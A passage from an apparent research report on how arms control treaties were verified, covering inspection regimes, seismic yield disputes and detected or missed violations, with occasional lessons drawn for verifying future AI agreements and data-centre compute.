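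Inspectors first carried out baseline inspections, then watched the missiles being destroyed and confirmed that bases had closed. After that, they made short-notice visits under a shrinking quota. *Design Matters* (2018), by VERTIC, a London organisation that studies verification, gives the quota as 20 visits a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five. Each country could make up to 185 visits in total. Inspectors could visit only facilities that were or had been on the declared list, so American inspectors who suspected an unlisted factory had to rely on satellites.

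The most unusual provision was permanent monitoring at one factory in each country. From June 1988, thirty Soviet inspectors lived in Utah and kept watch outside the Hercules plant, which had made Pershing II missiles. They checked any departing vehicle long enough to hold a banned missile, as The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* describes. Thirty Americans did the same for thirteen years outside the missile factory at Votkinsk, in a region that had been closed to foreigners. The length rule helped the hosts because inspectors had no reason to look inside anything too small to hold a banned missile.

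The Soviet Union had to give up the SS-20 missile but could keep the longer-range SS-25. The two had similar first stages and each travelled in a closed canister, and measuring length at Votkinsk was not enough to tell them apart. Inspectors at missile bases therefore measured the neutrons coming through the canister wall. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one, so their neutron patterns differed, and inspectors could tell which missile was inside without opening the canister or examining the warhead. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* contrasts this method with the lack of any comparable signal from an AI model.

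This worked because both sides knew which two missiles they were comparing and had agreed on a measurement to distinguish them. An auditor checking whether a model hides a dangerous capability usually has no reference copy of the "banned" version to compare it with.

The INF Treaty had no end date, but its inspections stopped in 2001. American monitors stayed on at Votkinsk for some years under START I, a later treaty. VERTIC argues that the lack of inspections made a later dispute over a Russian cruise missile harder to settle, since the United States had only its own intelligence to rely on.

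### Counting warheads under covers

START I, which the superpowers signed in 1991, limited long-range weapons instead of banning them. A limit is harder to verify than a ban because inspectors have to count the weapons, whereas a single missile of a banned type is proof of cheating.

The two sides exchanged data and tracked each missile from the day it was first counted to the day its owner destroyed or converted it. Mayhew and colleagues describe a 74-page inspection protocol, which covered subjects from counting rules to the monitoring of missile factories. It also provided for exhibitions, at which each side displayed a type of weapon so that the other would recognise it later. Despite this detailed protocol, the inspections mostly involved simple measurement, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023).

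New START, signed in 2010, simplified the rules, capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, and allowed 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, the inspectors chose one missile, and the hosts exposed its front section for them to count the warheads. The hosts could cover each warhead first, so that the inspectors saw how many objects there were but not their exact shape. The inspectors then compared the total with the declared figure for that missile.

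Under New START, which expired in February 2026, inspectors chose one missile and counted its warheads. The count revealed little about the several hundred other missiles, but the hosts did not know which one the inspectors would pick, so they had to keep their declaration accurate for all of them.

### A challenge inspection, hour by hour

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993 goes further than any of these treaties in one respect, because its members can demand an inspection of any place in another member's territory, declared or not. Article IX, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, grants this right, and a long annex, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, sets out the procedure.

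A government that suspects another country of making nerve agent at an undeclared pesticide plant can ask the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the treaty's inspections, to inspect it. The request has to identify the site, the rule that the plant may be breaking, and the evidence. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection within 12 hours, but only if 31 of its 41 members vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Under the test ban treaty, by contrast, an inspection needs 30 votes in favour to go ahead.

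The slowest timetable the rules allow, with the shortest notice, would run like this.

When one state accuses another of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention and requests an inspection, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) tells the accused state which site its inspectors want to see. No inspector may be a citizen of either state. The accusing state may send an observer. The accused state can refuse to admit the observer, but the final report will mention the refusal.

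The team lands at 8 p.m. on Monday, and the two sides discuss the perimeter, the line around the area to be inspected. The accusing government has proposed a perimeter, which must run at least 10 metres outside any building. The accused state has 24 hours to accept it or propose another. Its alternative must contain the whole of the original area, so the state can enlarge the area but can't exclude any building in it.

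By 8 a.m. on Tuesday, the accused state must be recording every vehicle that leaves the site. It has known the location for 24 hours, and until now nobody had to log what left.

By 8 a.m. on Wednesday, 36 hours after landing, the team must be at the perimeter. It starts monitoring the exits itself and can inspect departing vehicles, within negotiated limits, but not people or their private cars. It can immediately take air, soil and waste water samples in a strip up to 50 metres wide outside the perimeter. If the two sides still disagree about where the perimeter should be, they have another 72 hours to settle it, after which the accused state's version applies.

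The accused state must let the inspectors in by 8 a.m. on Saturday, 108 hours after they landed and five days after it learned where they were going. Whichever perimeter was adopted, the inspectors are entitled to access within the area that the accusing government first requested.

How much inspectors see at a plant depends on managed access. Plant staff brief them on the layout, and the accused state points out what it considers sensitive and unrelated to chemical weapons. The inspectors write a plan, and the two sides then negotiate which rooms the inspectors can enter, what samples they can take and which records they can read. The inspectors have to start with the least intrusive method they think will be sufficient.

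The accused state can remove papers from offices, log off computers and cover equipment, which the annex calls shrouding. It can also restrict chemical analysis to testing for the presence or absence of chemicals listed in the treaty or their breakdown products. Inspectors would learn whether a sample from a pesticide plant contained nerve agent, but not how the pesticide was made. An information barrier works in much the same way.

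The inspected state can also propose random selective access. If a plant has 40 buildings, for example, inspectors might be allowed to enter only 10, but they choose which 10. If one building contains nerve agent, they have a 25% chance of picking it. If two do, the chance of finding at least one rises to about 44%. These odds are fairly poor, which is why the other rules matter.

The most important of those rules is the duty to offer other proof. If the accused state withholds access, it must make "every reasonable effort" to show that whatever it is hiding has nothing to do with the accusation. It might lift part of the shroud over a machine, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. The inspectors do not have to prove that the machine makes nerve agent. A state may limit access if its constitution protects private property or restricts searches, but it may not use these protections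 to conceal a violation.

The inspection can last up to 84 hours, so this one would end by Tuesday evening unless the accused state agreed to extend it. The final report must describe how much access and cooperation the inspectors received. If the state covered up half the plant, the inspectors would have to report that even if they found nothing.

No government has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, so there is no record of use by which to judge the most carefully drafted access right in arms control. There have been rehearsals, and the records of the Conference on Disarmament, where governments negotiated the treaty, list a Spanish report on a trial run in June 1992. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested an inspection in Syria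 in 2018 instead of launching airstrikes. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states don't use the right when a great power backs the suspected violator.

### How the two methods fit together

The table compares the treaties. "Refusal" means the inspected state's right to keep inspectors or aircraft out altogether, as opposed to limiting what they see.

| Regime | Remote layer | On-site right | Notice | Limits on view | Right of refusal |
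|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I and ABM Treaty | National technical means | None | None | Existing building practices may hide things | No visits to refuse |
| Open Skies | Agreed flights | None | 72 hours | 30 cm cameras, no signals recording | Only for flights that break the rules |
| Test ban treaty (not in force) | 337 facilities | Search the site of a suspected explosion | Team arrives within six days of the request | 1,000 square kilometres | None after 30 of 51 members approve |
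| IAEA before 1997 | Cameras and seals | Agreed points in declared facilities | Usually 24 hours to a week | Little beyond declared material | Yes, outside declared locations |
| IAEA with Additional Protocol | Cameras and seals | Whole nuclear sites, other places if questions arise | 24 hours, or 2 hours during a visit | Managed access | None at nuclear sites; elsewhere the state must offer other proof |
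| INF | National technical means | Listed sites and one factory gate | 16 hours for short-notice visits | Only items large enough to matter | None at listed sites |
| New START | National technical means, data exchange | 18 visits a year to declared sites | 32 hours | Covers over warheads | Temporary exemptions in exceptional cases |
| CWC challenge inspection | No network of its own | Anywhere | 12 hours | Shrouding, restricted sampling, random selection | None, unless the council stops it |

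SALT I, the ABM Treaty and Open Skies relied on remote observation, without inspectors on the ground. From the INF Treaty onward, negotiators usually combined remote observation with on-site inspection. Satellites could look for undeclared bases, which INF inspectors had no right to visit, and inspectors could count the warheads inside a missile, which satellites could not see.

The INF Treaty also required the Soviets to cooperate with remote observation. At some Soviet bases for permitted missiles, the Americans could ask for a display up to six times a year. The Soviets then had six hours to open the shelter roofs and bring the missiles out, so that American satellites could count them without inspectors on site.

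The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) has no sensor network, but a government still needs some reason to suspect a pesticide plant before it can request an inspection. That reason will often come from the government's own intelligence.

A broader count comes from a two-day online research sprint that the Alva Myrdal Centre held in April 2026. More than 20 teams used its database, which records who inspects under each treaty verification mechanism, for what purpose and with what access. Andersson Sundén and colleagues analysed 99 mechanisms from 1959 to 2015, which they assigned to 33 agreements. In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues assigned the same 99 to 31 agreements, so the totals should be treated with a little caution.

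The clearest result is that parties inspect each other more often under bilateral treaties than under multilateral ones. They do so in 58 of the 61 bilateral mechanisms (95%), but in only about 20 of the 38 multilateral ones. Of the other multilateral mechanisms, about 10 use a body that the treaty created and about 8 use an existing outside body. Mutual visits are harder to organise among a hundred countries than between two, and an accusation from a neutral body is harder to dismiss as political. Institutions also carry out 9 of the 13 challenge verifications, but only 21% of all mechanisms.

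Chennery and colleagues found that institutional inspectors tend to get into wider areas, while states that inspect each other tend to look more closely at particular items. For example, the CWC gives inspectors the right to go anywhere, and New START lets them count the warheads on one missile.

Institutional inspectors use remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of states that inspect each other. This makes sense because an institution with hundreds of sites to cover can leave cameras running but can't post thirty people at every gate. However, the ratio is based on only 21 institutional mechanisms, and a single clause about cameras counts the same as a worldwide sensor network. The ratio reflects what treaty drafters chose and is weak evidence that their choice worked.

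Article XV of the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe, which had 22 original signatories, bans both interference with national technical means and concealment. The test ban treaty bans interference too. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that all 10 clauses against interference and all 7 bans on concealment are in bilateral treaties. Given the two multilateral examples, their conclusion that a multilateral AI treaty with such a clause would be novel goes too far. Drafters of an AI agreement would have precedents for protecting satellite images or other intelligence about data centres.

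*Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scores how demanding each treaty was from 0 to 100, giving most weight to the number of mechanisms and the depth of access. The team chose the weights, and users can change them. START I scored highest at 58.69, followed by New START at 56.84 and INF at 53.74. Open Skies scored 36.47. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections but still scored 18.82, so the scale is better for ranking treaties than for judging how much any one of them reveals. The team found that treaties on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but there were so many exceptions that the politics of the negotiation often explained a score better than the danger did.

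The timing supports that reading. Governments concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the following decade, according to Wan, Tefera and colleagues, even though chemical and nuclear weapons had not become less dangerous.

For AI, Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose relying mainly on continuous monitoring of computing power and using inspections to follow up on anomalies. They would also let an anomaly trigger a challenge inspection automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation.

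## Cases that tested observation from a distance

Monitoring from outside and inspecting afterwards works only if monitors notice violations and analysts interpret them correctly. Several past disputes can be used to check both, because one government accused another based on outside evidence and better evidence emerged later. In one of these disputes, the accuser was almost certainly wrong.

### A radar in the wrong place

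In July 1983 an American spy satellite photographed a radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia, although the ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only at the country's edge, facing outward. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* reports that the structure rose ten storeys above its surroundings and that the Soviets had been building it for several years without American intelligence noticing.

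Moscow replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space. This was shrewd, because the treaty exempted space-tracking radars.

The photographs were good evidence of where the radar stood and which way it faced, but not of what the Soviets meant to do with it. The Los Angeles Times wrote that it could be the "battle manager" of a nationwide missile defence. In June 1986 CIA analysts concluded instead that the radar would close a gap in the early-warning network, and that the Soviets had put it in the wrong place to save money and be near transport. The analysts were right, as Hoffman recounts in *The Glasnost tours* (2010), but the government did not declassify any of their report until 2000.

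In December 1986 Vitaly Katayev, who worked on arms control for the Communist Party's Central Committee, admitted in an internal memo that the radar broke the treaty. In April 1987 Jane's Defence Weekly printed a commercial satellite photograph that appeared to confirm the American charge, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987). That September the Soviet physicist Yevgeny Velikhov took members of the US Congress and some journalists to the site, where they took over 1,000 photographs without interference.

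The visit made it harder for Moscow to deny the violation, but the denials continued. Gorbachev offered to halt construction for a year, while Secretary of State George Shultz insisted that the radar be dismantled. In November 1987 the five senior Soviet officials who handled arms control recommended holding out for concessions. To make it easier for Moscow to back down, the State Department's *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk* suggested that it could dismantle the radar and salvage some of the investment. The Americans also warned that there would be no new strategic arms agreements until Moscow corrected the violation, according to New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance*.

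In October 1989, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze finally called the radar an "open violation" in a speech the Los Angeles Times covered in *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. He said the leadership had needed time to learn the whole truth, although he had signed the November 1987 memo.

More than six years passed between the first photograph of the radar and the admission, and better satellites would not have shortened the delay. The delay did little harm. *Presidential Report to the Congress* (Hafemeister, 2005) calls the radar a clear-cut violation, but one that would not have helped the Soviets much in shooting down American missiles.

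American officials did much worse at Sary Shagan, a Soviet test range where satellite photographs could not show the power of a laser under a roof. In 1985 a Pentagon booklet claimed that the Soviets had two ground-based lasers able to attack satellites, and an artist's sketch showed a domed building at the range firing a beam into the sky. When Velikhov brought American scientists there in July 1989, they found lasers equivalent to industrial ones that anyone could buy in the West. The staff had tried to bounce a beam off a satellite but never succeeded.

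### Soviet explosions and Nevada rock

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Neither country ratified it for many years, but from 1976 both said they were keeping to the limit.

Seismometers abroad record how strongly an explosion shakes the ground. Seismologists express this as a magnitude, mb, and convert it into a yield using a formula fitted to explosions of known size. For a long time the known explosions were mostly American ones in Nevada. Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give published formulas for the main Soviet and American test sites, with the yield Y in kilotons:

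- Semipalatinsk, Kazakhstan: mb = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y
- Nevada: mb = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y

A Soviet test of exactly 150 kilotons, the legal limit, would have a magnitude of 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.176 = 6.08, where 2.176 is the logarithm of 150. An analyst who treated the test as if it had happened in Nevada would use the second formula and get log Y = (6.08 − 3.92) / 0.81 = 2.67, or a yield of about 470 kilotons, roughly three times the limit.

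The gap arises because the deep rock under Nevada is unusually hot, perhaps partly molten, and absorbs much of the energy of the waves that mb measures, while the cold rock under Semipalatinsk transmits it. The size of the gap depends on the formula used. *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR* (Sykes, 1991) fits a slightly different formula to part of the Soviet site, and with that formula the same test would look like about 650 kilotons in Nevada.

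American researchers had demonstrated the difference between the sites by the early 1970s. According to Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, the US government refused to accept this difference until 1977, and then subtracted only 0.2 from Soviet magnitudes when the evidence supported at least 0.4. Because the magnitude scale is logarithmic, this was a large error.

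| Correction subtracted from the magnitude | Apparent yield of a 150-kiloton Soviet test |
|---|---|
| None | 467 kilotons |
| 0.2 (US government, 1977) | 264 kilotons |
| 0.35 | 173 kilotons |
| 0.4 | 150 kilotons |
| 0.45 (Evernden and Marsh) | 130 kilotons |

The figures in the table come from the two published formulas. The government kept its own constants secret and raised its correction several times, so its estimates will have differed from these.

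In March 1987 the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the limit. Hafemeister, who was the State Department's technical lead on nuclear testing, recalls that the agencies split three to three and Reagan broke the tie. The State Department, the Energy Department and the CIA did not think a violation was likely, while the arms control agency, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Defense Secretary's office did. Hafemeister believes the process was politicised to relieve pressure for a complete test ban. That is one participant's opinion, but the even split suggests that the agencies were not judging by the seismograms alone.

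Even with a perfect correction, random measurement error would put some compliant tests above the limit. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), written for Congress, found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests could have central estimates above the 150-kiloton limit. The same methods put about as many American tests above it.

Random error is of little use to a cheater. It may make one oversized test look legal, but the tester can't know that in advance, and each further test raises the chance of a reading too high to dismiss as error. A wrong correction is more troublesome because it pushes every reading in the same direction, so analysts could have collected another hundred magnitudes of the same kind without noticing the mistake.

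Seismologists could detect the bias in mb yield estimates by using Rayleigh waves, which travel along the surface and largely bypass the hot rock under Nevada. For 33 Soviet tests, Evernden and Marsh found that the uncorrected mb yields were three to four times larger than the Rayleigh-wave yields. The Rayleigh waves served somewhat like the second source that audit theorists recommend, and measuring them did not require inspectors to visit the test site.

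### Instruments at the test sites

*Test ban compliance*, an article in *Science*, argued that remote seismic methods were too inaccurate for effective verification. The Reagan administration wanted an on-site method called CORRTEX, in which technicians drill a hole beside the one that holds the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. The shock wave crushes the cable and shorts it out from the bottom up, and the speed at which this happens indicates the yield. CORRTEX requires foreign staff and equipment at every test, and it can't detect a secret test somewhere else.

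In July 1986, before the US government had gained access, a team led by Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, began setting up seismic stations near Semipalatinsk. The Soviet military disliked the idea, so the agreement required the team to turn off the monitors if Soviet testing resumed. The team therefore could not record the disputed explosions, but recordings of distant earthquakes would still help by showing how well the local rock carries seismic waves.

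In the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, the United States and the Soviet Union each exploded a device of between 100 and 150 kilotons at its own test site and let the other side measure it there with cables and seismometers. The official results stayed secret, but Sykes cites a New York Times report that the Americans measured the Soviet explosion at 115 kilotons and the Soviets measured it at 122. In *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, Sykes and Ekstrom (1989) used existing formulas to estimate the yield of the same explosion from seismic waves at 113 kilotons.

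The experiment confirmed that the seismologists had been right, but its larger effect was on politicians. The first Bush administration dropped the "likely violation" charge in 1990. Hafemeister writes that this change took on-site measurements, though it should not have needed them. The treaty's ratification followed that December, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits it to the experiment's success.

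Access also improved what observers could later learn from a distance. With one explosion of known size, analysts can calibrate the formula for that site and apply it to both old and new recordings of tests there. The Office of Technology Assessment put the uncertainty in remote estimates of Soviet tests at a factor of two under the methods then in use, and thought better methods and calibration could reduce it to a factor of about 1.3. For an explosion estimated at 150 kilotons, the likely range would shrink from 75–300 kilotons to about 115–195.

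Sykes re-estimated the yields of the Soviet tests from 1976 to mid-1988. Five had average estimates above the limit, the highest at 170 kilotons, though all were consistent with compliance. Sykes could not rule out cheating by 10% or less, but a 1973 test, conducted before the limit applied, stood out clearly at 193 kilotons.

A similar approach may be useful for AI. An analyst estimating a data centre's computation from its power draw needs a conversion factor, which depends on the chips and how efficiently the operator runs them. If inspectors could measure a few known workloads on site once, later outside readings of the same building would be more informative, at least until the operator changed the chips.

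Calibration helps less with very small explosions. The Office of Technology Assessment found no credible way to hide a test above 10 kilotons, but a country might muffle a smaller one by setting it off in a large cavity in salt. Sykes calculates that full muffling would cut the seismic magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion from 4.46 to 2.61, so monitors would have to distinguish it from small earthquakes and mining blasts.

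Monitoring from a distance was not hopeless, for two reasons. First, Khalturin and colleagues found about a hundred times fewer detectable mining blasts than the yield formula predicted, partly because miners set off their charges in sequence instead of all at once. This eased experts' fear that the blasts would swamp the monitors. Second, Sykes points out that a country using a nuclear explosion to make the cavity would need one 12 to 55 times larger than the test it hoped to hide. Foreign seismometers would detect that first explosion even if they missed the test. But a country could make the cavity more quietly by dissolving salt with water, and many more places are suitable for that method.

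### An outbreak with a cover story

An anthrax outbreak that began in April 1979 in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people. The city had a military microbiology laboratory, and the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans biological agents in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. Reports of the outbreak reached the West some months later, largely through émigrés. In 1980 the United States asked the Soviet Union to explain, and the Soviets said the victims had eaten contaminated meat.

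Satellites could not show whether the anthrax outbreak came from bad meat or a laboratory accident. Bad meat was plausible because livestock catch anthrax, and either cause would have filled the hospitals. To tell them apart, foreigners needed to examine the victims' lungs and find out where the victims had been on a particular day, and they could do neither. Even proof of a leak would have left room for argument, because a laboratory may legally keep anthrax for work on vaccines.

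In a follow-up to its January 1984 report on Soviet compliance, the United States Government reaffirmed that the Soviet Union had violated the biological convention and was "likely" to have broken the limit on nuclear tests. The government was right about the biological weapons, even though outsiders could measure almost nothing about them. As far as anyone can tell, it was wrong about the nuclear tests because it misinterpreted years of instrument readings.

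By 1990 Moscow had begun to offer more details about Sverdlovsk, as New Paradigms Forum notes, but the added detail did not make its account more truthful. In 1988 Soviet doctors had toured the United States with medical evidence for the claim that contaminated meat had caused the outbreak, and some American scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found it plausible.

In 1992, thirteen years after the outbreak, President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military had caused it. Russia then let Meselson and a team of researchers into the city. They interviewed families and plotted where the victims had lived and worked. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the military laboratory. Local pathologists had kept tissue samples, which showed that the victims had inhaled the spores. The investigation didn't require advanced equipment, but it did require people in Sverdlovsk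 who were free to ask questions.

### A reactor in a plain building

Syria's agreement with the IAEA required it to declare its nuclear facilities, including new ones. Around 2001 it began building a reactor in the desert near the Euphrates without telling the agency.

Like the Krasnoyarsk radar, Syria's reactor was large, fixed and slow to build. But a radar must face the open sky, and Syria could hide it behind plain walls and a false roof. The reactor drew cooling water from the river, so it had no cooling towers that would have revealed its purpose. American analysts had satellite pictures of the building but could not tell what it was for. In 2007 they received photographs taken inside it, which showed a reactor of a North Korean type. Israel bombed the site that September, and Syria cleared the wreckage and put up another building there.

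IAEA inspectors visited the Syrian site once, in June 2008. Their samples contained particles of processed uranium that did not match anything Syria had declared. Syria said the particles came from Israeli munitions, which the agency thought unlikely, and refused further access to the site. The agency could have asked for a special inspection but never did. It concluded in 2011 that the building had "very likely" been a reactor. By then, about ten years had passed since construction began and nearly four since Israel destroyed the building.

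A single visit to a demolished site produced physical evidence that satellites had not, though not enough for a definite conclusion. American officials were confident about the reactor but much less confident about a weapons programme, because they had not found a plant for extracting plutonium from the fuel. For a satellite analyst, a data centre is more like this reactor than like the radar.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) states that the IAEA's older system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared facilities. But in every case, the weapons programme became known or ended before it produced a bomb.

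### Satellites with the other side's help

By April 2026 nothing had replaced New START, as Mayhew and colleagues noted. A few months before the treaty expired, Morić, a physicist at Princeton, and Korda, who studies nuclear arsenals at the Federation of American Scientists, proposed an interim agreement without inspectors in *Inspections without Inspectors* (2025). They argued that because Russia had suspended its part in New START and opposed intrusive inspections, an agreement that required such inspections was unlikely to be reached.

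They call their method "Cooperative Technical Means". Each side would keep to New START's limits, resume exchanging data and help the other's satellites see:

- Crews would open silo doors as a satellite passed, to show whether there was a missile inside.
- Mobile launchers and bombers would carry unique markings that analysts could read from space.
- For warheads, the parties could agree to count each type of missile as carrying a fixed number. Otherwise they could expose the front ends of missiles during a satellite pass.
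- Radar satellites would watch the traffic around storage sites, in case somebody moved weapons in or out.

Under the INF Treaty, Soviet crews displayed missiles for American satellites, which set a precedent for one state helping another observe it from a distance. UNIDIR (2025), the UN's disarmament research institute, describes a looser version in which states make voluntary commitments and let others check them with commercial satellites and other public tools.

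Morić and Korda concede that their scheme would not eliminate uncertainty. A satellite can count the objects on top of a missile but can't tell a nuclear warhead from a decoy, so the count gives only an upper limit. The count also applies only to the moment of the display. They worry that both countries could load hundreds of extra warheads onto existing missiles, and a crew could do that after the satellite had passed. New START's inspectors had the same problem, but they chose which missile to inspect. A display would provide stronger evidence if the observing side also chose the missile, shortly before it took place.

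Another objection concerns the use of SALT II as a model. Both superpowers followed the treaty until 1986 without inspections, although the US Senate never ratified it. During those years, Washington accused Moscow of violating it by encrypting radio data from missile tests and deploying a prohibited new missile, and said Moscow had probably deployed another banned type. Such encryption interferes with remote monitoring. The agreement held for a while but did little to reassure either side.

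*Nuclear Monitoring and Verification Without Onsite Access* (Glaser and Niemeyer, 2021) says that remote methods may complement inspections and make them less intrusive. On the evidence of Krasnoyarsk and Syria, that is the safer view. Morić and Korda's proposal looks sound for silos and bombers, which are large and which their owner agrees to show, but it is much weaker for warheads in storage. They would reply, with some justification, that the real alternative at the moment is no agreement at all.

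### Violations nobody found

All these cases are on record because somebody noticed something, so they leave out violations that nobody noticed. There is no good way to estimate how many of those there were.

The INF Treaty required the Soviet Union to destroy its SS-23 missiles, and by late 1989 it had destroyed all the ones it had declared. In early 1990 East Germany announced that it was eliminating SS-23s of its own. Although the United States had satellites overhead and inspectors at Soviet bases, it first learned of these missiles from that announcement. Hafemeister gives a total of 72 in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria. Moscow said that it had handed them over before the treaty took effect, but Washington decided that Moscow had negotiated in bad faith and probably broken the treaty. American negotiators had not asked about missiles in allied hands, partly because they did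 not want to discuss the Pershing missiles that West Germany owned.

Baker finds that the strongest verification system of each kind, including the INF Treaty's, has had no known major failure and has detected the few known attempts at serious violation. Whether the SS-23s count as a major failure is debatable. The bigger difficulty is that the finding can cover only known violations and failures. If one system detects five out of five violations and another detects five out of ten, the historical record will show five violations and five detections for both.

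## Cases in which inspectors were deceived or mistaken

Inspectors can miss a violation at a site they visit regularly. Iraq started its nuclear weapons programme at a research centre that the IAEA was already inspecting, and the agency's findings about what it checked there were accurate.

### Two visits a year to Tuwaitha

Iraq ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, promising not to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the IAEA verify its nuclear material. At Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, it declared two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store. Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, estimates that these occupied little more than a quarter of the site. Richard Hooper, a former inspector interviewed by the American government laboratory PNNL for *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, recalls that inspectors had access to four specific locations at Tuwaitha,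 which had hundreds of buildings.

In 1981 Israel bombed another reactor at the site. According to NTI's *Iraq Nuclear Overview*, Iraq had hoped to get plutonium from reactors it acquired openly, but after the bombing it turned to enriching uranium in secret. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, from under 1% in natural uranium to about 90% for a weapon. Rosenthal and colleagues describe how Iraqi scientists built and ran enrichment equipment, separated a little plutonium and worked on the part of a bomb that starts the chain reaction, all in buildings at the site that inspectors never visited. The production plants were at other sites that Iraq had not declared.

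Inspectors call a declaration *correct* if everything in it is accounted for, and *complete* if nothing is missing from it. Iraq's agreement with the IAEA covered both, since it applied to all nuclear material in the country, but the agency checked little besides correctness. Jacques Baute, who joined the IAEA's Iraq team in 1994, told PNNL that governments, and not only the agency, had chosen a system based on trusting states that had signed the treaty to keep their word.

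Even a correct declaration did not guarantee that inspectors would detect a diversion promptly. In August 1990, after invading Kuwait, Iraq ordered its scientists to extract highly enriched uranium from the reactor fuel that the IAEA was inspecting. NTI cites an IAEA estimate that this could have produced enough for one small bomb by the end of 1991. Iraq had declared the fuel, and inspectors had found it where it should be. But they came only twice a year, around April and November, so Iraq could have started work on the fuel months before anyone noticed it was missing. The Gulf War interrupted the project.

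Inspectors had no routine right to enter the building next door. They also lacked information that might have led them to ask, because several governments that were intercepting Iraq's purchases of parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, did not tell the IAEA. Rosenthal and colleagues suggest that one reason was that the purchases did not show which building in Iraq to inspect. Similarly, an auditor who tests every model on a developer's list has not checked whether the list is complete.

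### Inspecting a defeated country

The UN Security Council gave inspectors far greater powers in April 1991 as part of the Gulf War ceasefire terms. They could go anywhere in Iraq without warning, question anyone and demand any document. Baute calls these "dream conditions" and doubts that any country would ever accept them in a treaty.

In its first declaration, Iraq denied having any material usable in nuclear weapons. When inspectors reached Tuwaitha in May, they found that Iraqi workers had stripped the bombed buildings, wrecked some further and scattered rubble from elsewhere to cover the traces. At another site, Tarmiya, the Iraqis said they had been making transformers. Thorne writes that the team found nothing to disprove this but noticed an enormous electricity supply, which did not fit that account.

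The team's photographs were more useful than its on-site conclusions. Back in Vienna, a veteran of the American wartime bomb project sorted them into two piles, one showing a large hall for the first stage of enrichment and the other a smaller hall for the second. The layout resembled that of the American plant at Oak Ridge, which had used huge magnets to separate uranium isotopes.

Reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha as soon as the first team left. A second team tracked the discs, which were enrichment magnets, to a military camp, but guards kept the inspectors out for three days, and by then the discs were gone. The team then learned of a new location and arrived without warning. Guards again stopped it at the gate, but two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving through a rear exit. Two others chased the convoy and photographed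 nearly a hundred heavy vehicles, many with their loads exposed. Iraqi personnel fired warning shots, according to FAS's *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*.

On 7 July Iraq declared three methods of enrichment and revealed nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported. The inspectors had a legal right to enter both camps, but both times guards kept them out until access was no longer useful. They got their evidence because they arrived by surprise and someone found a vantage point.

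Other kinds of evidence filled in the rest:

- **Samples.** Inspectors wiped surfaces at Tarmiya, and a laboratory found traces of nuclear material that a transformer factory could not explain.
- **Documents.** In September 1991 a source inside Iraq revealed where officials were temporarily hiding the programme's papers. Inspectors seized them, and Iraqi forces trapped the team in a Baghdad car park for days. The Iraqis also took most of the papers away for about six hours and removed those on weapon design, but the inspectors still obtained a progress report that described work on a bomb.
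- **Interviews.** Iraq often supplied spokesmen who had learned a script. Hooper recalls that some of the world's best centrifuge experts could not make sense of an Iraqi design until, after two years, Iraq produced the right man, who cleared it up in five minutes.
- **Purchase records.** Inspectors noted the serial numbers of machines they found and asked the manufacturers what else they had sold to Iraq. If a company had sold five machines and inspectors had seen one, they went back and asked for the other four.

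In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq then handed over much more information, and inspectors obtained a large cache of documents from a farm. They learned more about the centrifuges and the explosive part of the bomb. According to NTI, Kamel and another defector also provided evidence of the 1990 plan to use the reactor fuel. More than four years of inspections with almost unlimited legal powers had not produced a full account.

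Baute says that outside information, including what defectors provided, was extremely important but a limited part of the whole. The timing supports him. FAS reports that inspectors had finished most of the destruction by November 1992 and found relatively few prohibited items afterwards. Kamel's later defection revealed a good deal about the programme's history but added much less to what inspectors needed to destroy.

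### Visits to Soviet biological laboratories

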